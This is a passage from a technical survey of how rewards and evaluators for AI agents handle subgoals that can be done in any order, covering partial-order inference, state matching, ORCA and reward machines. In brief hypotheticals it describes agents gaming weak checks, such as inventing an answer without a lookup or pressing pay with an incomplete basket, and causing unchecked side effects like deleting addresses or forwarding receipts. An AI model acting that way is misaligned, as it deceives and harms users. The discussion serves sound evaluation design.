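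BPOP (Bayesian Partial Order Planning; Li et al., ICML 2026) is a statistical method that assumes each trajectory follows some hidden partial order, with occasional errors. It looks for the partial orders that best explain all the trajectories together.

Their model assumes that an agent usually picks its next action from the frontier, the unfinished subgoals whose prerequisites are complete. The probability that it picks action *a* is

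p(a) = (1 − ε) · w(a) / Σ w(b) + ε / r

The sum covers all actions *b* in the frontier, and *r* is the number of unfinished actions. The first term is zero if *a* is outside the frontier. The agent slips with small probability ε, in which case it picks an unfinished action at random. The weight w(a) is (1 + d)^β, where *d* is the number of unfinished actions that depend on *a*, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers actions that unlock others. The researchers regard this preference as a convenient assumption, not a literal account of how agents decide.

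BPOP computes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it avoids counting the valid orders, which is very hard for large tasks. On a workflow with 22 tasks, BPOP took about two hours, while a method that does count them would have needed over 1,000.

Suppose we compare the true partial order for the purchase with a strict rule that allows only L A B S P, and set ε to 0.01. If L A B S P is the only reference, it is about six times as likely under the strict rule, because that rule specifies every step. But L S B A P breaks the strict rule twice, and each break divides its likelihood under that rule by several hundred. Together, the two references are about 3,300 times as likely under the true partial order.

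BPOP samples many partial orders, favouring those that explain the trajectories well. By default, it keeps an ordering between two actions if it appears in at least a third of the samples. The threshold is a third because each pair has three possibilities: A must come before B, B must come before A, or they can come in either order.

### How varied the trajectories must be

The example also shows that the method needs trajectories that vary in order. If every trajectory adds the book before the pen, there is no way to tell whether that order is required or just habitual. Li and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of truly free pairs that appear in both orders in the data.

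They tested BPOP on six cloud-computing tasks with 5 to 12 actions each, such as setting up a private network, a server and a database. Cloud architects wrote the correct dependency graphs. The table shows averages over the tasks. F1 measures how closely the arrows in the inferred graph match those in the correct graph, and the last column shows the share of successful trajectories that fit the inferred order.

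| Target coverage | F1 | Trajectories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 78% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.41 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.87 | 75% |
| 100% | 0.86 | 85% |

Accuracy jumps between 80% and 90% coverage. Another table in the paper gives higher F1 values (0.55 to 0.65 for coverage up to 80% and about 0.95 above that), but the jump is in the same place.

Real trajectories fell far short of this level. The researchers collected 54 trajectories from several language models, and coverage was 100% for the simplest task but only 12.5% to 53.3% for the other five. To test higher coverage, they added valid orders drawn at random from the architects' graphs. The best results therefore show how well BPOP can work with varied data, but not that agents produce such data on their own.

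A developer who doesn't know the correct graph can't calculate coverage. Li and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories from several models, with settings that make their choices more random. The developer counts the pairs that have appeared in both orders and stops collecting when the count levels off. But the count can also level off because the models tend to choose the same orders. On the task with the lowest coverage, nine trajectories showed only one in eight of the free pairs in both orders.

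If agents did vary their order freely, inferring which tasks can be reordered would not take many attempts. In a scientific workflow with 41 tasks and 576 pairs that could occur in either order, 19 simulated trajectories were enough for 95% coverage. The researchers kept only trajectories that showed at least one pair in a new order, so an unselected sample would need to be larger.

### Missing and surplus requirements

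Li and colleagues use the inferred graph to run tasks automatically, without asking a language model to plan each step. For this purpose, a missing requirement is worse than an extra one, because it can cause an action to start too early.

This happened in one of the cloud tasks, where the software tried to set the access rules for a security group it had not yet created, and the run stopped with an error. Even with graphs inferred at full coverage, running the graph alone completed only four of the six tasks. A version that called a language model after an error completed all six. It used about 79,000 tokens in total, compared with 234,000 or more when a language model planned every step.

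The default threshold of one third reflects this difference by keeping many orderings that are probably unnecessary. On the cloud tasks, raising the threshold to one half reduced the graphs' F1 from 0.75 to 0.51, because many real requirements appeared in only 30% to 40% of the samples.

These errors have different consequences for a matcher. If the inferred order for the purchase unnecessarily requires the book to come before the pen, the matcher rejects three of the six valid orders. If it instead lacks the requirement that the address must come before payment, the matcher accepts all six valid orders and two invalid ones. In those two, the shop would refuse the payment, so a simple check that every call succeeded would catch the mistake. Such a check can't correct the rejection of the three valid orders in the first case.

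A missing requirement is more serious when the environment doesn't enforce it, as with the rule that an agent must get consent before charging a card. The designer should add such rules by hand, whatever order is inferred from the trajectories.

The last column of the table above shows how much surplus requirements could affect scoring. Even at full coverage, the orders BPOP inferred rule out 15% of the successful trajectories it inferred them from, so a strict matcher using these orders would reject that share of correct work. An older method, Inductive Miner, accepted every trajectory at every level of coverage, but it did so by leaving out many real requirements. Developers should therefore check an inferred order against known successes and failures before using it for scoring.

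### Keeping only the steps that references share

*PROGRM* (2025) also looks for what successful trajectories have in common, but it keeps shared steps instead of shared orderings. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both trajectories, with or without other steps in between. The method has three stages:

1. It groups successful trajectories of the same task if the length of their common subsequence, divided by the length of the shorter trajectory, is above 0.6.
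2. It reduces each group to its common subsequence, which the researchers call a recipe.
3. It compares each new trajectory with the recipe that it completes most fully. A step that matches position *k* in a recipe of *n* steps gets a progress value of k/n. Any other step keeps the value of the last match.

These values then train a model that estimates progress during reinforcement learning.

The method suits tasks with one main sequence and some useless detours, because it drops the detours. It works badly when subgoals commute. For example, the longest common subsequence of L A B S P and L S B A P keeps only three of the five subgoals, which are login (L), one of A, B and S, and payment (P). The three options for the middle subgoal tie, so the method chooses among them arbitrarily.

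If the recipe is L B P, an agent that follows the valid order L A S B P gets no progress for adding the book or setting the address. An agent that logs in, adds only the pen and presses "pay" gets a progress value of 1, even if the shop refuses the payment. Shared orderings avoid both problems because they keep all five subgoals and drop only the order of the middle three.

The two references have a similarity of exactly 3/5, so they just miss being grouped under the published rule, and each becomes a full five-step recipe. A new valid order, such as L B A S P, matches only four steps of either recipe, so one necessary step still gets no credit. Which step this is depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

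The researchers tested the method in an Android app for the how-to site WikiHow, where the environment marks real milestones, so they could compare progress values from recipes with those from the milestones. The model trained on recipes had an average error of 0.126 at the milestones, compared with 0.036 for the model trained on milestones. The agent trained with the recipe model completed 59.3% of 150 test tasks, and the agent trained with the milestone model completed 62.0%. An agent whose reward model judged only final success completed 58.7%, one task fewer than the agent trained with the recipe model.

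*PROGRM* attributes the gap between recipes and milestones partly to imperfect matching of actions and to meaningless steps left in the recipes, such as needless scrolling. The experiment doesn't separate these causes from the effect of reordered subgoals, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from requiring one common order.

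## Rewarding arrival at demonstrated states

A person demonstrating a task might open a file by double-clicking it, while an agent selects it and presses Enter. Both leave the file open. A matcher can give credit when the agent reaches a state that the demonstration also reached, whatever actions led there, instead of listing every acceptable action.

The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it imitation from observation. Ordinary imitation learning copies an expert's actions, so it needs a record of them. A video of someone opening a door shows where the hand and the door were at each moment, but not which motor commands would make a robot move the same way. The robot has to find its own actions, and its reward measures how closely its progress resembles the video.

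### Whole states and single facts

Comparing states doesn't by itself remove the dependence on order. Suppose the demonstration of the purchase is L A B S P (log in, add the book, add the pen, set the address, pay). After three steps, the demonstrator has both items in the basket and no saved address. An agent that follows L S B A P has only the pen in the basket and a saved address after three steps. It completes the same purchase without ever reaching the demonstrator's third state.

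*Whole-state matching* gives credit only if every compared variable has the demonstrated value. *Fact-by-fact matching* gives credit for each fact separately. The purchase has five facts: user logged in, book added, pen added, address saved and order paid.

| Agent's order | Demonstrated states reached (of 5) | Demonstrated facts achieved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| L A B S P | 5 | 5 |
| L A S B P | 4 | 5 |
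| L B A S P | 4 | 5 |
| L B S A P | 3 | 5 |
| L S A B P | 3 | 5 |
| L S B A P | 3 | 5 |

An agent that picked among the valid orders at random would average 73% under whole-state matching, slightly worse than the 77% it would get from comparing actions step by step along the recording. The problem grows with the number of subgoals that can come in any order. In a task with ten such subgoals, an agent that orders them at random reaches on average only about 1.3 of the 10 demonstrated states, including the final state.

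Fact-by-fact matching gives every valid order full marks, but it can also pass invalid ones. In the order L A S P B, the agent pays for the book and then adds the pen, yet it still achieves all five facts. The designer can prevent this by narrowing the last fact to "a paid order contains the book and the pen". The agent can achieve that fact only by adding both items before paying, so in this example it achieves only four facts.

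The matcher also has to keep track of facts that were true earlier. Paying empties the basket, so a check at the end would find no items in it.

Whole-state matching needs a complete snapshot of the environment and a list of variables to ignore, such as timestamps. Fact-by-fact matching needs a way to read individual variables, such as a database query or the text on a screen, and someone has to choose which variables to check.

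### Essential states in phone apps

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies fact-by-fact matching to 496 tasks in 57 Android apps, and calls the facts *essential states*. Annotators complete each task while software records their actions, the screenshots and a text description of everything on each screen. They then mark what a successful attempt must show. For emptying a shopping cart, they mark the message "Your cart is empty" and a second piece of text that identifies the cart page.

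Each mark has its own comparison rule. A rule can require text to match exactly or only to have a similar meaning. It can also require that something is absent from the screen, that an app is installed, or that the agent clicked a particular button.

The matcher works in two steps:

1. It looks for a screen in the agent's recording that shows the right page. It compares the name that Android gives the page or, if several pages share a name, the similarity of their text.
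2. It checks the marked items on that screen.

The essential states must appear in the annotated order, but this rarely matters, because in 441 of the 496 tasks they are all on one screen. For example, an agent searching for a rental car might need to apply three filters, and all six possible orders lead to the same results.

Four agents attempted the tasks, and people judged 121 of the attempts successful. LlamaTouch recognized 96 of these, or 79%. A matcher that required the recorded actions in order but allowed extra ones in between recognized one, and a matcher that required exactly the recorded actions recognized none.

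LlamaTouch also accepted many failed attempts. Its average accuracy of about 95% doesn't reveal this, because only 6% of attempts succeeded and action matching scored 94% just by rejecting nearly everything. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for each agent imply that LlamaTouch passed 171 attempts, 75 of which people had judged unsuccessful. Those 75 were about 4% of all failed attempts, but 44% of the attempts LlamaTouch passed.

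Checking less makes mistaken passes more common. When the researchers kept only the page names and the approximate text comparisons, 23% of attempts passed. The agents are long out of date, and a more capable agent would fail less often, leaving fewer attempts for the matcher to pass by mistake. But a matcher used in training also has to judge weak agents, because most agents fail often early in training.

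### Key nodes on live websites

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses *key nodes*, steps that every route through a task must include. In one task, the user wants top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes. The agent can reach the page of upcoming movies from the site's home page or a search engine, then filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. The key nodes are reaching the page, applying the filter and sorting the results.

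The matcher checks the web address where possible, because addresses often record filters and tend to stay the same when a page's layout changes. For example, a check for free wifi looks for "WiFi.free" anywhere in the address. This tests a single fact, so it works whichever filter the agent applies first. A check for the exact address the annotator saw after the first of two filters would test a whole state and fail an agent that started with the other filter. If the address doesn't reflect a step, the matcher checks what the agent clicked or typed.

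The tasks come from Mind2Web, an older dataset of recorded web use. Of 780 sampled tasks, 96 no longer worked on the live sites. The researchers dropped another 142, about one in five of those that still worked, because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to define. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 each. Over three months, seven of these tasks expired and the recorded routes for another 11 changed.

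The best agent in the main experiment, which used GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the test tasks.

Pan and colleagues also found that checking the last key node alone was enough in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. In the other 58, an agent could reach that node without completing the task. A matcher on a live website can't inspect the site's database, so it has to record evidence of earlier steps as they happen. LlamaTouch checks a single screen in most tasks, so the same problem may explain some of its false acceptances.

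Another experiment used key nodes to give the agent feedback as it worked. After each step, a second model assessed the agent's progress and gave it feedback. Without feedback, GPT-4 reached 46.9% of the key nodes and completed 16.9% of 130 tasks. With feedback from a second model that was given the key nodes, GPT-4 reached 52.3% of them but completed only 12.3% of the tasks. The second model also decided when the task was finished, so it may have stopped some attempts too early.

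### A graph of state checks

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, has 120 tasks on a Linux desktop, an Android phone or both. It arranges its checks in a dependency graph, and each check is a yes-or-no test of the current state. For example, one might test whether a saved file contains the right edit, regardless of which editor the agent used.

After every action, the evaluator tests the current state against the frontier, the set of checks whose prerequisites have all passed. The *completion ratio* is the share of checks that pass.

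The researchers built most of the graphs from 36 templates for smaller subtasks, each with one to four checks. They could join two subtasks if one produced what the other needed, such as a file to edit. They made 104 of the tasks this way and wrote the other 16 by hand.

GPT-4o had the highest completion ratio, 38.01%, and completed 14.17% of the tasks. People had a completion ratio of 85.10% and completed 75% of the tasks. When the researchers split the work between agents for different devices, the completion ratio fell to 33.34% but the success rate was still 14.17%, so only the completion ratio showed a difference.

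An arrow in this graph delays a check but doesn't always enforce the order of the actions. Suppose the graph requires a record of the customer's consent before a charge to their card. If the agent charges the card first and records consent afterwards, the consent check passes and the charge check enters the frontier, where it also passes because the charge is still there. The milestone graphs described earlier have the same weakness for states that persist. To enforce the order, the designer has to check timestamps or the actions themselves.

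### Covering a video's frames in order

Some tasks do have one required order. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, study tasks of this kind, such as grasping a stick and then using it to push a bottle. The robot learns from one video, which may move faster or slower than the robot can. The researchers found problems with three existing ways to match the robot's frames to the video's:

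- *Optimal transport* pairs the frames so that the total visual distance is as small as possible, with no regard to order. A robot that visits the right places in reverse can earn the same reward as one that visits them correctly.
- *Dynamic time warping* keeps the frames in order, but lets many of the robot's frames match one frame of the video. A robot can wait at the second subgoal until almost the end and earn as much as one that finishes the task.
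- *TemporalOT* pairs only frames that occur at similar times. If the video speeds up partway through, the robot still learns to spend equal time on each part, and may run out of time.

The objection to optimal transport matters most when a frame doesn't show what happened before it, as with a robot's position. It matters less in the purchase example, where the two items in the basket and the saved address show that the earlier steps took place.

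The researchers propose ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), which rewards the robot for covering the video's frames in order at any speed. It first turns the distance d between the robot's frame at time t and frame j of the video into a match between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ · d(t, j))

The constant λ sets how quickly the match falls with distance. ORCA then calculates C(t, j), which measures how well the robot has covered the first j frames in order by time t:

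C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j) }

The first term preserves coverage from earlier moments. The second multiplies the coverage of the previous frames by how well the robot matches frame j now. For a video with n frames, the reward at time t is

reward(t) = C(t, n − 1) · P(t, n)

To earn a high reward, the robot must have covered all the earlier frames and must currently match the last one.

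### What ordered coverage does to free subgoals

The purchase example shows why this reward penalizes subgoals that commute. Suppose the video's frames are the five demonstrated states, the distance between two states is the number of facts that differ between them, and each differing fact halves the match.

An agent that follows the demonstrated order L A B S P has a reward of 1 after paying. An agent that follows L S B A P never reaches the second and third demonstrated states. It comes within one fact of each, so each miss halves its coverage, and its reward after paying is 0.25. An agent that follows L A S B P or L B A S P misses one state and earns 0.5.

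An agent that follows the demonstration up to the address and then stops also earns 0.5, because it covers the first four frames perfectly and is one fact away from the last. It earns twice as much as the agent that completed the purchase in the order L S B A P. With this measure of distance, the unfinished purchase earns more for any positive λ.

ORCA is meant for tasks with a fixed sequence, such as assembling a machine, and the penalty is appropriate for them. Matching the frames in any order would not make ORCA suitable for the purchase, because each frame still shows a whole state. For example, no frame shows a saved address before any item has been added.

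### ORCA's results

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The score compares how long the robot stays in a successful state with how long an expert does.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
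| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Distance threshold | 0.16 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is ORCA's 4.5-fold improvement over TemporalOT, the best of the frame-matching methods. A simpler method, which counts a subgoal as complete once the robot is close enough to it, also outperformed TemporalOT, and ORCA's improvement over that method was about threefold.

In four tasks where a simulated humanoid had to move its arms while standing, ORCA averaged 43.3 time steps in a successful state, and TemporalOT averaged 6.55.

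ORCA training normally starts with a TemporalOT phase. On the humanoid tasks, where TemporalOT almost always failed, skipping this phase raised ORCA's score to 62.9. In the bottle task, skipping it lowered the score from 1.25 to 0.46, because the robot learned to push the bottle without picking up the stick. Its arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the earlier frames. ORCA's reward for following the right order can therefore be too weak when a near miss looks similar to a completed subgoal.

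### Reaching states found by exploration

A designer can avoid the order problem by asking for one state instead of a sequence. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, train language-model agents this way, using states that a random explorer has reached. No person or stronger model has to demonstrate anything. The method has four steps:

1. A program takes random valid actions in the environment and saves the text that the environment returns.
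2. The researchers remove error messages and other uninformative text, then choose a varied set of targets. They replay the exploration from the same starting point three times and keep only targets that appear every time.
3. The agent starts from that point and sees the target text. It earns 1 if the environment's response matches the target exactly, apart from minor formatting, and 0 otherwise.
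4. After this stage, the agent trains on ordinary tasks with written instructions.

The researchers tested the method in ALFWorld, the household simulation described earlier, and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that two sizes of the Qwen3 model completed.

| Model and environment | No training | State targets only | Ordinary tasks only | State targets, then ordinary tasks |
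|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| 4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| 8B, ALFWorld | 75.2 | 77.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 |
| 8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Training on state targets was a weak substitute for training on ordinary tasks, but it helped when done first. The combined method used up to 80 more training steps than ordinary training alone. The extra steps probably don't explain the whole gain, because the researchers chose the length of ordinary training so that the baseline would level off.

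A test of transfer between environments controls for extra training more directly. Before training on ALFWorld tasks, one 4B model trained on ScienceWorld state targets and another trained on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks for the same number of steps. After the ALFWorld training, the first model completed 89.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and the second completed 86.9%, compared with 86.1% for a model with no ScienceWorld training.

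Random exploration also produced better targets than exploration by a strong language model. After ordinary training on ScienceWorld, the 4B model completed 55.5% of tasks when its targets came from random exploration and 52.6% when they came from the language model. Lei and colleagues suggest that the language model visited fewer kinds of states because it stayed close to the tasks people write.

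Because each exercise has a single target, the agent can finish free subgoals in any order. The exact comparison could still penalize some orders if the text lists objects in the order the agent put them down, as with the basket stored as a list in an earlier section.

Some targets also describe an action more than a state. One ALFWorld target is the message "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." If the agent heats the potato and then looks at it, the potato is still hot but the message is different. About a quarter of the 4,256 ALFWorld targets are messages about heating, cooling or cleaning something. The agent has to take the right action to trigger one of these messages, so this part of the training resembles action matching.

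### Lookups that leave no trace

State comparison can't check an action that changes nothing. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and Rome, the database is the same whether the agent looks up both cities or makes up the answer.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, address this by combining a comparison of states with a comparison of actions. Their system builds simulated services for training agents that use software tools, and its reward is

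reward = α · trajectory match + (1 − α) · state match − γ · length penalty

The trajectory match compares the agent's tool calls with a reference, and the state match compares the final databases. The length penalty discourages unnecessary calls, and α and γ set the weights. The researchers also mark arguments whose values don't affect whether a call is correct. A limit on the number of search results could be one such argument, since it can differ between equally good attempts.

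Suppose α is 0.5 and the length penalty is zero. In the weather task, an agent that makes both lookups earns 1. An agent that guesses still earns 0.5, because it leaves the database in the expected state. GRPO would favour the first agent if both were in the same group, but a group in which every agent guessed would provide no training signal.

The trajectory match can make the reward depend on order again. If it compared calls position by position, an agent that completed the purchase in the order L S B A P would score 0.6 on actions and 1 on the final state, for a total of 0.8. An unordered comparison of actions would give it the full 1.

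Xu and colleagues tried five values of α and measured accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. Accuracy was highest, at 41.38%, when α was 0.5. Comparing only actions or only states gave worse results, so each comparison seems to supply something the other misses. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from lookups.

LlamaTouch and WebCanvas also check some actions. In LlamaTouch, 99 of the 1,379 essential states are clicks or typed text, which annotators used when the screen didn't show enough evidence of a step.

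### States that a shortcut rightly skips

A demonstration also passes through states that the task doesn't need. Suppose the user asks an agent to open Microsoft Excel, installing it first if necessary, and go to the login page. The demonstrator may have installed the app, but an agent whose phone already has it should skip that step. LlamaTouch therefore marks only the open app and its login page as essential.

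Annotators can overlook such cases. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting YouTube through the Play Store. An annotator who sees the demonstrator press "Uninstall" might mark that click as essential, but if YouTube isn't on the phone, the task is already complete and the agent has nothing to press. The researchers suggest expert review and separate sets of essential states for different routes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for key nodes.

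The penalty for skipping a state depends on how the matcher combines its checks. If it averages five checks, skipping one lowers the score by a fifth. In ORCA, a frame that the agent never comes close to can reduce the whole reward to almost zero. In CRAB's graph, an unnecessary check that never passes also blocks every check that depends on it.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Mem*, limit the damage by rewarding the outcome separately. Their system stores workflows from earlier attempts, such as opening the mail app, selecting a recipient, typing the message and sending it. When the agent attempts a similar task, it earns

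reward = λₒ · outcome + λₚ · (completed subtasks / all subtasks in the workflow) + bonus

The weights λₒ and λₚ control how much the outcome and the progress count. The bonus goes to agents that succeed without seeing the stored workflow.

Suppose an agent taps an email address on a contact's page, which opens a draft with the recipient already filled in. A reward model identifies which subtasks are complete. If it counts the filled-in recipient as a completed subtask, the agent loses no credit. If it requires the agent to select a recipient, the agent gets 0.75 for progress but still earns the full outcome reward. With the outcome weighted at 1, progress at 0.5, and no bonus, the agent would earn 1.375, compared with 0.375 for an agent that wrote the email without sending it.

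Training can still penalize the shortcut, because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose all eight attempts succeed without guidance, but four take the shortcut and lose progress credit for the subtask they skipped. The rewards then differ only by that credit, so those four receive an advantage of −1 and the others +1, however small the weight on progress. The agent would learn to avoid the shortcut even though it works.

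Xiao and colleagues' system partly remedies this by turning successful attempts into new workflows, so a shortcut can become a reference for later attempts. The system prefers workflows with more past successes but also tries less-used ones, which gives the shortcut a chance to accumulate successes.

Another option is to check only states that no route can avoid, but this can leave few intermediate checks. If the shop adds a "buy now" button that bypasses the basket, the agent can skip the "book in basket" state, so it no longer qualifies. The designer can still check that the paid order contains the book, but the agent gets no credit for progress before payment.

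### Side effects outside the comparison

An agent can make every demonstrated fact true and still do harm. In the purchase example, it might also delete the user's other saved addresses or sign the user up for a subscription. A fact-by-fact matcher wouldn't detect these changes, because they aren't on its list of facts to check. The designer can forbid particular events, as with the minefields described earlier, but has to think of them in advance.

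Whole-state matching is better suited to this problem. Comparing complete databases, as the state match in *ENVFACTORY* does, would detect a deleted address or an unwanted subscription even if nobody had anticipated it. All six valid orders of the purchase end in the same state, so a designer can measure progress with individual facts and compare the whole state only at the end.

The final comparison should ignore variables that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps, but check everything else. For the purchase, it would require one new order, the new address and no other changes to the account.

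Comparing full states requires an environment that can produce a full snapshot. Simulated services can, but a live website shows only a few pages at a time. *STATE2STATE* compares only the text that the environment returns after an action. An agent could therefore match the target text, "The fridge 1 is open" followed by the right contents, even after making a mess in another room.

Even a full database may leave out some consequences. If the simulator doesn't store sent emails, an agent that forwarded the user's receipt to a stranger would still end in the expected final state. The final state also doesn't show harm that the agent reverses before the end, such as turning off a security alarm and turning it on again an hour later. To catch these cases, the matcher has to check the actions or the states in between.

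## Reward machines that accept every valid order

Some rules, such as getting consent before charging a card, depend on what happened earlier in the attempt. To account for this history in training, developers can use a *reward machine*, a small automaton that receives events from the environment, records how far the task has progressed, and issues the reward. They can build one from a single sequence of subgoals, a partial order, or every plan that reaches the goal.

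### How a reward machine works

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for assigning rewards. A separate *labelling function* turns what happens in the environment into events such as "book added". After each action, the machine moves to a new state or stays where it is, and outputs a reward.

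In one of their examples, a robot has to bring coffee and mail to an office. The reward machine has five states: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, both, and delivered. The robot can collect either item first, because either order leads to the state "both", and it can learn to start with whichever is closer.

The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state. The machine state records which subgoals are left, which helps when the environment doesn't show progress, as in the shop that returns to the same home screen after each subgoal. However, a finite machine can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a page.

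The machines in this section track progress but signal success only at the end. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) gives a reward of 1 for the step that completes the plan and 0 for every other step. Varricchione and colleagues give −1 for every step until the goal and 0 for the step that reaches it, so finishing sooner gives a higher total reward. Neither rule rewards the agent for finishing only four of the purchase's five subgoals.

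### Building the machine from plans

A machine built from one sequence has a state for each position in it and moves forward only when the agent finishes the next subgoal. For the purchase sequence L A B S P (log in, add the book, add the pen, set the address, pay), the machine has six states. Suppose the agent follows the valid order L S B A P. The machine moves forward at L and A but stays where it is at S, B and P. The agent has completed the purchase, but the machine is still in the state where adding the pen is the next subgoal, so it never issues the reward.

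For a partial order, Illanes and colleagues use one state for each set of finished actions. The machine moves forward whenever the agent finishes an action in the frontier. They create states only as needed, so the machine for the purchase has states only for the ten sets counted earlier.

Varricchione and colleagues build a *maximally permissive reward machine* from all the partial-order plans for a goal, so it accepts both the iron and the rope bridge in the earlier example. They list every valid order of every plan and create a state for each distinct unfinished beginning, plus one goal state. The purchase has 18 states: the goal state and 17 unfinished beginnings, made up of the empty one, L alone, three with two subgoals, six with three and six with four.

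The last column of the table shows how the machines grow if there are ten free subgoals between login and payment instead of three.

| What the machine records | States for the purchase | States with ten free subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Position in one sequence | 6 | 13 |
| Set of finished subgoals | 10 | 1,026 |
| Full order of finished subgoals | 18 | 9,864,103 |

The ten-state machine accepts the same six orders as the 18-state one. Suppose one agent has finished L, A, B and another has finished L, B, A. Because the subgoals commute, both agents are in the same environment state with the same subgoals left. Any series of actions from here earns both agents the same reward, so one machine state can represent both histories. The 18-state machine uses a separate state for each history, so an agent that stores separate values for each machine state has to learn twice how to set the address.

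This argument works for any single partial order, but not for every collection of them. Suppose an agent must sign two contracts and then file them in the order in which it signed them. The two valid sequences are "sign A, sign B, file A, file B" and "sign B, sign A, file B, file A". After both signatures, the set of finished subgoals is the same in each sequence, but the next required step is different. A machine that recorded only the set would accept an agent that signed A first and filed B first. The machine must also record which of the partial orders the history still fits.

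### Why permissiveness can't lower the best result

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the maximally permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from one partial-order plan. That policy, in turn, is at least as good as the best one under a machine built from one sequence. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and "at least as good" means that it earns at least as much on average from every starting state. The argument has three steps:

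1. All the machines are for the same task in the same environment, and they reward completion in the same way. They differ only in which orders they accept.
2. The sequence is a valid order of the partial-order plan, and that plan is one of the plans in the full set. Any policy that the agent can learn from the sequence is therefore also available under the partial order, and any policy available under the partial order is also available under the full set.
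3. The best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it.

The second step limits which plans the theorem can compare. If grass is close and iron is far away, a sequence for the rope bridge can beat a partial-order plan for the iron bridge, because that sequence isn't one of the plan's valid orders.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement. If every order of the purchase steps takes the same number of clicks, the best policies under all three machines are equally good. But setting the address first may save a few clicks if the shop opens the address form straight after login, and the agent can benefit only if its machine accepts that order.

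Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a similar ranking for partial orders and sequences. The ranking holds because a plan rules out some policies, and the best policy may be among them. By the same reasoning, the best result an agent can achieve without a plan is at least as good as the best it can achieve with one, so the benefit of a plan is faster learning.

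### When the best policy is also best for the task

A machine can be as permissive as its plans allow and still rule out the fastest way to do the task, if the description behind those plans leaves that way out. Varricchione and colleagues call a description *adequate* for a goal if it meets two conditions:

- The description contains the facts that define the goal.
- A policy that reaches the goal in the fewest actions produces all the events of at least one plan, in an order that the plan allows.

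If the description is adequate, the best policy under the maximally permissive machine is also the best policy for the task. A description of the bridge task that doesn't mention grass fails the second condition whenever the rope bridge is quickest. The "buy now" button from the previous section causes the same problem in the purchase example.

Adequacy is hard to check in advance because the designer has to know something about the fastest solution before the agent has found it. This is manageable in a small game, but on a website with many shortcuts, the designer may not know them all.

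### The CraftWorld experiments

Varricchione and colleagues tested the machines in CraftWorld, the Minecraft-like game from the bridge example. They used three tasks:

- *Bridge:* build either kind of bridge.
- *Gold:* build a bridge and use it to reach gold.
- *Gold or gem:* collect gold as above, or make an axe and use it to mine a gem.

The bridge and gold tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequences, and the gold-or-gem task has three plans and seven sequences. For each task, the researchers made ten maps of 41 by 41 cells and trained one agent per machine on each map. Training lasted 10 million steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they tested the agent from five fixed starting positions.

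In all three tasks, agents with the maximally permissive machine earned the highest rewards but took the longest to reach a stable level, especially in the gold-or-gem task. Agents with a partial-order plan earned the second-highest rewards, and those with a single sequence earned the lowest.

The researchers describe one gold-or-gem map in detail. From the chosen starting position, the best plan was to mine the gem.

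| Machine | Steps to complete the task |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| Gem plan | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge | never finished |

The iron-bridge agent still couldn't complete the task after all 10 million training steps. The paper doesn't explain why, and neither does the theorem, because it compares the best possible policies and this agent never learned one that worked. The route may have been too hard to find by random exploration. If so, a single plan can also slow learning when it is the wrong plan.

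The experiments probably show the permissive machine at its best. The researchers chose maps and starting positions so that different plans would be quicker from different places, and they pooled the results of all the single-plan agents, including those whose plan suited the map badly. A designer who could pick a good plan for each map would lose less by using only that plan, as the gem agent's 60 steps show. But with a machine that includes all the plans, nobody has to make that choice, and the agent can choose a different plan for each starting position.

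### Slower learning and long lists of plans

Varricchione and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the machine's flexibility, which gives the agent more options to try. Part of the slowdown may come from how they build the machine. Their rule gives nine states for the bridge task, but seven are enough if histories that end with the same materials share a state. For the gold-or-gem task, the rule gives 20 states when 11 would be enough, while a machine for a single sequence needs five or six. The experiments didn't include a version with merged states, so they don't show how much of the slowdown comes from extra options and how much from duplicate states.

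Illanes and colleagues' 2020 experiments show more clearly how much training a restriction can save. Their agents learned skills, such as fetching coffee, and a controller that chose between them. In the last of four office tasks, an agent restricted to a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about ten steps of the optimal route. An agent that could choose any skill at any time needed at least 1.8 million to do as well, though it eventually came within five steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state without skills or plans, found the optimal route after 3.85 million training steps.

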